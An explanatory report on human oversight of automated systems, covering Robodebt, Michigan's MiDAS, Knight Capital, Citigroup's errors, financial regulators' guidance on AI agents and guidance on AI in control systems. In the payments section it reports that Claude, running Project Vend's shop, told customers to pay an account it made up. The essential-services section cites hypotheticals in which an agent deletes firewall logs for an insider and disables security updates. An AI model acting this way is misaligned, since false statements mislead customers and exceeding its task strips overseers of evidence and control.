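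When someone did not reply, it was just as likely that the letter had gone to an old address, or that a former employer had closed and nobody could supply the payslips, as that the figures were right. This weakens the government's defence that it averaged income only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to correct the figures.

### The warnings that officials set aside

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told two ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved it, so people had reviewed the scheme before it began, but the proposal they were given left out the scheme's main defect.

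Later warnings had little more effect:

- Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual debts but neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients could not easily use them.
- By January 2017 newspapers were full of demonstrably wrong debts, and welfare groups had explained the averaging problem to the government.
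- In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful. Officials never had the draft completed or acted on it.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme much earlier, but in 2017 he reported that its rules met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found not enough admissible evidence to prosecute either official, and cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

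Even in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman was satisfied with the redesigned process in its report *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*. The share of debts that the department reduced or cancelled after a person contacted it had fallen from about 16% to about 8%. But this figure includes an error only if the recipient noticed it and complained, so debts that people did not owe but paid without complaint were counted as correct.

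### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's system had a similar flaw but made a more serious accusation. Its full name was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to identify fraud and set penalties. A case could develop like this:

1. An employer reported that a worker had earned $6,500 in a quarter. She had earned it all in the first five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight.
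2. Averaging spread the wages over all 13 weeks, so she appeared to have earned $500 in each week for which she claimed benefits.
3. The system recorded the apparent difference as fraud, often without any official considering whether she had meant to deceive anyone.
4. State law set the penalty at 400%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 therefore became a demand for $5,000.
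5. If she did not pay, the state could take money from her wages and tax refunds.

The third step would have been wrong even with perfect wage data, because fraud requires intent, and a difference between two income figures cannot show whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that the system also accused people without all the facts it needed, because information had not been imported properly. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

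### Were 93% of the findings wrong?

State documents support error rates for MiDAS of 93% in fully automated findings and 44% in findings with some human involvement, but the two rates come from different reviews. A widely repeated comparison applies them to about 22,000 and about 31,000 findings respectively, and the second total is wrong.

| When the state reported | Findings reviewed | Who had decided them | Share reversed |
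|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | Software alone | 93% |
| May 2017, partial results | 14,454 | Software with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final results | 40,195 | Software alone | 85% |
| August 2017, final results | 22,589 | Software, then an investigator | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure and a total of 53,633 fraud cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases by then. The 31,000 figure probably comes from the difference, 31,206. But those were the cases the state had not yet reviewed, and many turned out to be fully automated.

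The best figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which put the reversal rate at 85% for automated fraud findings and 44% for those involving staff. These rates imply that about 34,000 automated findings and 9,900 investigated ones were reversed. The split between the two groups is uncertain, because the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 in August.

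People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said in August that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings when an employer would not provide weekly wages, so some were unproven rather than shown to be false. The reversal rate measures the share of fraud findings that the agency could not justify, and those findings could bring a fourfold penalty.

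### What the 41-point gap can show

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases sent to investigators, which may reflect the cases they received rather than their review. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and the agency has not explained why the system sent some to an investigator and decided others without one. If 56% of the cases sent to investigators involved real fraud, compared with 15% of the rest, the same gap would appear even if the investigators had approved everything.

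The gap could also understate the investigators' effect. The review covered only people who received a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose both groups began with 85 false accusations and 15 true ones in every 100, and investigators kept all 15 true ones. For 44% of the final findings to be wrong, they would have had to let through about 12 false accusations and stop the other 73, or 86% of the false ones. The published figures fit both an investigator who caught no errors and one who caught most of them, so the figures cannot supply the catch rate (d) in the earlier cost test.

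The final review excluded 4,955 cases that had gone through an appeal, which adds to the uncertainty. Open Minds reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, so the excluded cases may have contained many errors, but how they divided between the two groups is unknown.

An investigator had handled each of these cases, yet the agency could not defend 44% of the findings. Even without a comparison, this shows that human involvement was not enough to protect people from false accusations. The published documents don't describe that involvement, which may have been anything from a telephone interview to a single click.

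### A wrong rule and a missing reviewer

Both governments removed officials from many decisions, but this does not explain all the errors, because both also adopted a bad rule. A caseworker who applies income averaging as instructed will get the same wrong answer as the software, but more slowly.

In 2015, before Robodebt's online system existed, the Australian department that preceded Services Australia ran a manual version of the scheme, which Services Australia lists among its several versions. Staff handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt. This version was no more lawful than the automated one that followed.

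Michigan's partial results are similar. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. All other reasons combined led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Most of the errors that staff missed therefore came from the method they had been given.

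Other errors required someone to look at the individual case. Robodebt sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms, which an officer reading the file might have noticed. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the partial results came after contact with the claimant produced new information. To correct such mistakes, a person needs time to call the claimant or employer and the authority to drop the case, and the compliance officers whom Robodebt replaced had both.

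Review also limits how fast a wrong rule can cause mistakes. If an officer has to handle every file, a department that can process 20,000 files a year will make at most 20,000 mistakes in that time, while Robodebt could make that many in a week. But as with the hospital's duplicate accounts, testing the rule on a sample first takes less work than reviewing every file. Officials could have taken a few hundred old files, obtained the payslips and compared actual fortnightly income with the averages. Instead, the department launched the online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

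A test would not have helped if officials had ignored the result, as they ignored the legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that the government consider a law requiring agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. With these measures in place, outsiders could have found the averaging rule without waiting for a leaked document or a lawsuit.

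### Why a refund is not a rollback

In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund the money it had collected through averaging and cancel the remaining debts. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment in the later class action, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$1,970 each. Some of these people owed money, but averaging could not show how much.

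Refunding A$1,970 returns the government's accounts to their earlier state but doesn't undo the harm to the recipient. If she had paid with a credit card at a hypothetical 20% a year, she would have spent almost A$1,200 on interest in three years. Another person may have missed rent or gone without food. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts and writes that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

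Compensation has also taken years. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, and two of them sought to appeal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland described this as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing further evidence. Those who had repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss.

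Anyone seeking more must document the harm, which again means finding records from years earlier. The settlement also caps compensation for a psychiatric illness at A$50,000, which Beach considered reasonable because the total sum is limited. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered, far fewer than received unlawful debts. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual claims by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

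The government lost money too. It had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, but The New Daily reports that the scheme has cost more than A$2.4 billion. The online system also saved less labour than expected, because the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

Michigan's final review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. But in the partial results from May 2017, only 13% of the reversed cases involved a refund, often because the agency had not yet collected anything from the accused. Those who received no refund had still spent years with a fraud finding against them. Others had their wages seized, lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to the AI Incident Database's *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A separate $20 million settlement came after nearly nine years, according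 to the University of Michigan (2024).

Software can reasonably send a letter asking about a mismatch, because the agency can withdraw it with little harm done. A person should examine the case before the agency treats a missing reply as proof, adds a penalty or takes any money. If that check takes two hours at A$60 an hour and catches 80% of wrong debts, again using invented figures, it pays for itself once about 7.6% of debts are wrong. This calculation counts only the average A$1,970 that each person lost and assumes that a wrong debt is entirely wrong. Even the Ombudsman's favourable figure of 8%, which left out every unreported error, was slightly above that threshold.

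## Payments and trading: Knight Capital, Citigroup and AI agents that spend money

A wrong welfare debt takes weeks to collect, so an official could still check the file before any money moves. But financial software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone understands what it is doing. The best-documented cases, at the US broker Knight Capital and the bank Citigroup, did not involve AI agents. Knight's loss came from ordinary trading software, while Citigroup's errors began with people entering payments or trades by hand. AI agents have now begun making transactions too, and these older cases show which controls work when money moves quickly.

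### Knight Capital and the forgotten server

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight updated its order-routing software to take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later set out what went wrong in an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

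1. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never retested the function.
2. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
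3. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. As with Amazon's outage in 2025, no second person checked the change, and at Knight no written procedure required it.
4. On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. It could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it went on sending more.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

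Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen couldn't stop orders and didn't display the limit, so the person watching had to remember it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at that level might have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account also held positions from other sources, but even one set at $100 million would have stopped the router within a minute.

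The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Such a check costs far less than approving trades. If it cost $100 (an invented figure) and caught 80% of missed servers, it would pay for itself even if only one installation in 3.7 million led to a loss like Knight's.

### A rollback that spread the fault

While the orders were still going out, Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

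The new code was harmless, and the danger came only from servers that lacked it. The rollback restored the old code, which had been safe the week before because no incoming order carried the flag. Orders now carried it, and the rollback did not change them. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a sudden fault, but restoring one part of a system to an earlier state is safe only if the rest of the system is still compatible with that state.

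Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer, because it would have stopped the losses whatever their cause. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do this. A firm that lets an AI agent trade or make payments needs a similar way to disconnect it, and someone with the authority to do so before the cause of a problem is known.

Rolling back the software could not have reversed the trades either. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors had traded at those prices.

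### A law that requires limits before the trade

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
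- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The controls have to act before an order enters the market, so a screen that shows positions after the trades is not enough. The rule does not require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. It applies whether a trader, a script or an AI agent generated the order.

The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under it, according to the SEC (2013). Part of the difficulty is that each broker sets its own limits and assesses its own controls. Knight's staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

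The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is a weaker claim. The SEC found that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. The certification is meant to make somebody check, but eight senior employees had also signed a report for him that contained a similar mistake.

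### Citigroup and Revlon: three people with the same wrong belief

In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them roughly $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan.

The payment had passed what the bank called a six-eye check, according to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. One employee of a contractor entered the transaction, a second checked it and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. To pay only the interest, they had to change three fields in the software so that the principal would go to an internal account, but all three people believed that changing one field was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the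 amount, so the warning didn't surprise people who expected to pay interest.

Extra reviewers help most when their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If both have the same wrong idea of how the software works, the second adds nothing. The Revlon reviewers did examine the payment, but they compared it with a procedure that they had all misunderstood. They needed different information, such as the total about to leave the bank beside the interest due. Software could have made that comparison and blocked a payment more than 100 times the expected sum.

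Recovering the money took more than two years. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to give back more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They argued that the payment matched what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a mistake. Furman agreed with them in February 2021. The appeal court overturned his decision in September 2022, partly because the debt "was not due for another three years" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2022). In December 2022 the last of the lenders agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

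Citibank won in the end, but the result was hard to predict. This reason for returning the money applied only because the loan was not yet due.

### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's own check failed. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 per unit, and the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's true value.

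A single pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 from soft blocks, which a trader can. One button cancelled the whole basket and another overrode every soft warning at once. The trader chose to override, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining basket's value as about $196 billion.

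| Control | Could a person ignore it? | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | No | Stopped $248 billion |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Yes, the soft ones | The trader dismissed them together |
| Final confirmation of $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Missing data and closed markets | No | Kept out $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Only by actively releasing the orders | Suspended $163 billion |
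| Monitoring by two other teams | Yes | Neither team alerted the trader |
| The trader's own second look | Not applicable | Cancelled what was left |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. The warnings did not stop any of the order. One of them should have shown the total value, but because market data was missing, it showed only that the value could not be found. If the software cannot calculate the size of an order, it should block the order until it can.

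The trading algorithm also limited the damage, because it was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel the order. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million, while an index of European shares briefly fell by more than 4%.

The trader found the mistake by looking at a different system, which measured the desk's overall risk. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1 billion. The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts that team should have received. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

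According to the FCA, a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk only got one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the accident. There was already a limit on any single share order, but at $2 billion it was too high to be much use, and the bank later cut it to $250 million. In March 2020, the bank had also loosened a control that suspended trading after a sharp price move, because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it again before the accident. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

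Even a well-chosen hard limit catches only large errors. If the trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, a $4 billion limit would have let the order through. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also block genuine trades, the drawback considered in the earlier test. One solution is to block impossible amounts automatically and send unusual ones to a person, one at a time, so that there are few enough warnings that someone might read them.

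### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a client's account instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a republished Financial Times report, describes how it happened. Four payments for an account in Brazil were stuck after a sanctions check. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

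A second employee assigned to check the transaction missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. As with the London trade, the person who found the mistake was looking at its effect on other figures, not at the original entry.

No money left the bank. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, Citigroup said that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is plausible, since $81 trillion is more than thirty times the bank's total assets. But the screen still accepted an amount the bank could not have paid, which one line of code could have rejected without human judgement.

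Citigroup reversed this error within a day because it controlled both accounts. The Revlon money had gone to other firms, which could refuse to return it. Citigroup could have had the same problem here if the client had withdrawn the credited money before the reversal. An AI agent that posts entries in an internal ledger may therefore need less advance review than one that sends money out, provided that someone checks the balances before any payment relies on them.

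Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, in which it processed the wrong amount but recovered the funds, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal document seen by the Financial Times. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so it is unclear how Citigroup compares with its rivals. After the $81 trillion error, the bank promised fewer manual processes and more automatic controls. Automatic entry would remove the 15 zeros, but it would also remove the employee who might notice an odd amount, so the limits have to be in place first.

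### What financial regulators expect of AI agents

As of late 2026, the main US guidance on models used by banks does not cover AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaced a framework in place since 2011, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The OCC excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

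The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to agents. The guidance is fairly mild even for the models it does cover. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but will do so if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which covers AI agents under the government's preferred term, "super intelligence". The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists several controls that banks should consider:

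- restrictions on what an AI system may access and do;
- human approval for consequential decisions;
- records good enough to reconstruct the system's significant actions;
- procedures for suspending the system and reversing harmful actions.

Examiners may also ask whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). By that standard, the Revlon approvers had the authority to refuse but lacked the information. Steptoe adds that an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. That ranking is sensible because the drafting model cannot send money.

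But the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The market access rule is binding, so a broker that lets an agent send orders to an exchange must have automatic limits. A bank that lets an agent make payments has only been told that examiners may ask about its controls. Flexible guidance has an advantage while the technology is changing, since a detailed rule could soon be out of date. But a cap on how much money can leave in an hour would not go out of date in the same way, because it does not depend on which model requested the payment.

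FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, takes a similar approach to the OCC. Its Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminded brokers that existing rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. Its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, added a discussion of AI agents. It lists risks such as agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider where to involve a person in the process, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. Brokers don't have to follow these suggestions, but they must still meet their existing duties to supervise their business and keep records.

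British regulators already require trading systems to prevent erroneous orders, and the FCA fined Citigroup partly for breaking that rule. The firm was held responsible even though the London order began with a person's typing mistake, and a firm would presumably be held responsible for an AI agent's mistake too.

### An invented account and a signed purchase

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who paid through the payment app Venmo. Anthropic reported that for a time the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

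The sums were trivial because the shop sold snacks and novelties to office staff. A spending limit would not have helped, since the amounts were normal and only the recipient was wrong. Having a person approve every message would have been excessive. Instead, the shop could have stored its account details outside the model and had ordinary software insert them in each payment request. A business that pays suppliers through an agent can similarly restrict the agent to a list of approved accounts. A person would then need to review account details only when they are added or changed, which happens much less often than payments.

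Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, deals with purchases from sellers that a user may not know in advance. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what somebody has authorised. Anyone who later alters a mandate invalidates its signature. Suppose a woman wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, when she may be asleep. As Google described the protocol at its launch, the purchase would work like this:

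1. She tells her agent what she wants and signs an intent mandate. It sets the conditions for the purchase, such as a maximum price of $200 and a deadline.
2. The agent looks for tickets and receives an offer from a seller, with the exact items and price.
3. If the offer meets her conditions, the agent can create a cart mandate for that purchase without waking her.
4. The payment companies receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent was involved and whether she was present.
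5. The signed mandates remain as a record linking her instructions to the purchase and the payment.

If she is present, she instead reviews the final cart and signs it herself before the purchase goes through. With the intent mandate, she approves conditions in advance, and software decides whether a particular offer meets them.

The signed conditions offer more protection than the written instructions that failed at Replit, but only if a system outside the agent checks them. A seller or payment company can refuse a $240 sale when the limit is $200, but it cannot reliably check a condition such as "good seats". Even if every signature is valid, a dishonest website might persuade the agent to buy worthless tickets for $190.

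The price limit reduces the loss from such mistakes. If a review costs $20 in time and inconvenience and catches 80% of bad purchases, it is worthwhile for a $200 purchase only when more than 12.5% of such purchases would be a total loss. For most everyday shopping, a limit is therefore better than constant approval. But a limit on each purchase does not stop an agent from making fifty $200 purchases, which total $10,000. Knight's router did its damage through millions of small orders, and the market access rule covers both single orders and their total. A user's mandate should also cap the total and expire soon, since approvals in agent software can become outdated.

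The record is most useful in a dispute. If the woman set a limit of $200 and the agent paid $240, the mandates can show that the purchase exceeded what she authorised. But if she signed a limit of $2,000 without reading it, the record will show that she authorised the purchase, even though she never considered it.

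## Essential services: official guidance and European law on human oversight

Citibank eventually recovered the money it sent to Revlon's lenders, but an electricity company cannot reverse a command that has burned out a transformer or electrocuted a repair worker. Power grids, waterworks and similar services run on operational technology (OT), computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Deciding where a person should approve commands is harder here than in an office, because some commands have to take effect before anyone could read them and others can kill someone if they are wrong.

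### Why a circuit breaker acts alone

When a tree falls against a high-voltage line, a very large current can flow to the ground. A protective relay, which measures the line's current and voltage, detects this and makes a circuit breaker disconnect the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. The heat produced in the line is proportional to the time and to the square of the current, so at ten times the normal current, the line heats up 100 times as fast. If an operator took ten seconds to approve the disconnection, the line would produce about 100 times as much heat as it does with the relay. Under the earlier cost test, waiting counts against a review, and here the wait alone could destroy the equipment.

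Now suppose the company wants to take the same line out of service next week for repairs. In simplified form, the work goes like this:

1. Engineers check that the other lines can carry the load, even if one of them fails.
2. An operator writes out the switching steps in order, and a colleague checks them.
3. The operator opens the breakers at both ends and isolates the line.
4. The crew tests that the line is dead, connects it to earth and starts work.
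5. Nobody reconnects the line until the crew has reported that it is clear.

Reconnecting the line too early could kill the crew, and review takes only a few minutes. An AI agent might usefully draft the plan, but a person should approve it and each switching command.

Rollback is little help after a physical mistake. If an agent closed a breaker while a crew was working on the line, restoring the control system's database would make the screen show an open breaker while the line stayed live. If an agent set the chlorine dose at a waterworks too high, restoring the old setting would correct the dose from then on, but the overdosed water would already be in the pipes.

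People review the relay's decisions in advance, by choosing the conditions under which it trips and testing it. This works because the relay applies a fixed rule to a few measurements. A language model is much harder to approve in advance, partly because developers usually build some randomness into its output, so it can respond differently to the same input.

Fixed rules can also go wrong. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two countries' joint task force found that the uncontrolled spread began when a relay in Ohio disconnected a line that was overloaded but had no fault. The line's high current and low voltage resembled a fault. Operators at the utility FirstEnergy could have prevented the spread by cutting off some customers earlier, but their alarm software had failed nearly two hours before the line disconnected, and they did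 not know how serious the situation was. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a person with the authority to act also needs working instruments.

### What the agencies advise on AI in control systems

The US agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, where safety means the physical safety of people and property. Their main reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information, which could lead an operator to run equipment dangerously.

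The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. For example, a waterworks could make an agent stop and ask an operator whenever two pressure gauges give conflicting readings.

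Under the guidance, humans remain ultimately responsible for physical safety. This prevents a company from blaming the model but does not settle which humans are responsible, so the agencies tell owners to agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any contractor.

If the AI fails or its performance falls below a threshold set by the owner, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control. But CISA and its partners recognise that relying on AI can erode the manual skills this fallback needs. For example, if a waterworks needs manual control only once in three years, nobody on the night shift may ever have used it. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and their own senses.

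Companies should log the AI's inputs and outputs and record its actions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. Otherwise, an agent that works under an engineer's permissions can leave only the engineer's name in the log.

The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI without giving it permanent access to the network. This applies the principle of least privilege to the network. An AI system that only receives readings cannot send a wrong command, even if it misinterprets them.

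The guidance gives a fictional example of a use that fits these limits. An AI system reads data from an industrial generator and tries to predict failures 30 days ahead, which leaves maintenance staff plenty of time to check. But the agencies want false alarms to be rare, and ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a real warning sign appears on one day in 1,000. A model that always detects it, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days, would produce about eleven alarms in 1,000 days, ten of them false, and staff could soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

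All of this advice is voluntary. A utility that ignores it breaks no law unless some other rule imposes the same duty.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, CISA and its partners published joint guidance on AI agents, led by the Australian cyber agency ASD's ACSC, that is stricter about where companies should use them. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and tells them never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this would keep agents away from any command that could endanger people.

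Yet the same document recommends human approval before high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The two recommendations are compatible because an agent can turn a harmless task into a dangerous one. In one of the document's hypothetical scenarios, an agent that is allowed to install security updates has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes evidence investigators would need. In another example, an agent told to keep a system running disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies therefore want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own.

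ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. As with the three Revlon approvers, agreement adds little protection if the agents share a model or rely on the same faulty data.

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. For a utility, this is a reason to start with tasks such as summarising maintenance records, where staff can correct a mistake before it affects equipment.

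### What AI does in control rooms now

Essential services already use AI, but mostly for advice. CISA and its partners report that the AI used near the equipment is typically a predictive model, which estimates things such as when a pump will fail. Language models are more typical in the business network, where they may process data exported from the control system. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, which uses generative AI to analyse outage reports. Engineers had been searching these reports by hand.

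Google has gone further with the cooling of its own data centres. In 2018 its AI company, DeepMind, announced that neural networks, though not a language model, were choosing cooling settings every five minutes and applying them without a person's approval. The local control system first checked each setting against the operators' safety limits, and the operators could return to conventional control at any time. Cooling is well suited to this because temperatures change fairly gradually and the older controls remain available, neither of which is true of a power line with a short circuit.

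In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language models that help operate computer networks and cloud services. Here too, they found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run a system continuously. They asked whether safeguards grow with an agent's authority, and concluded that the evidence has not kept up so far.

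Their example is a service that slows down after a software update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few searches to narrow down the cause and proposes undoing the update. Before anything changes, separate software checks the proposal against fixed rules. The change goes first to a small part of the system and is reversed automatically if the problem gets worse. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers already have tools for testing whether a change would cut off a connection, and that even a correct final configuration can cause disruption while being installed.

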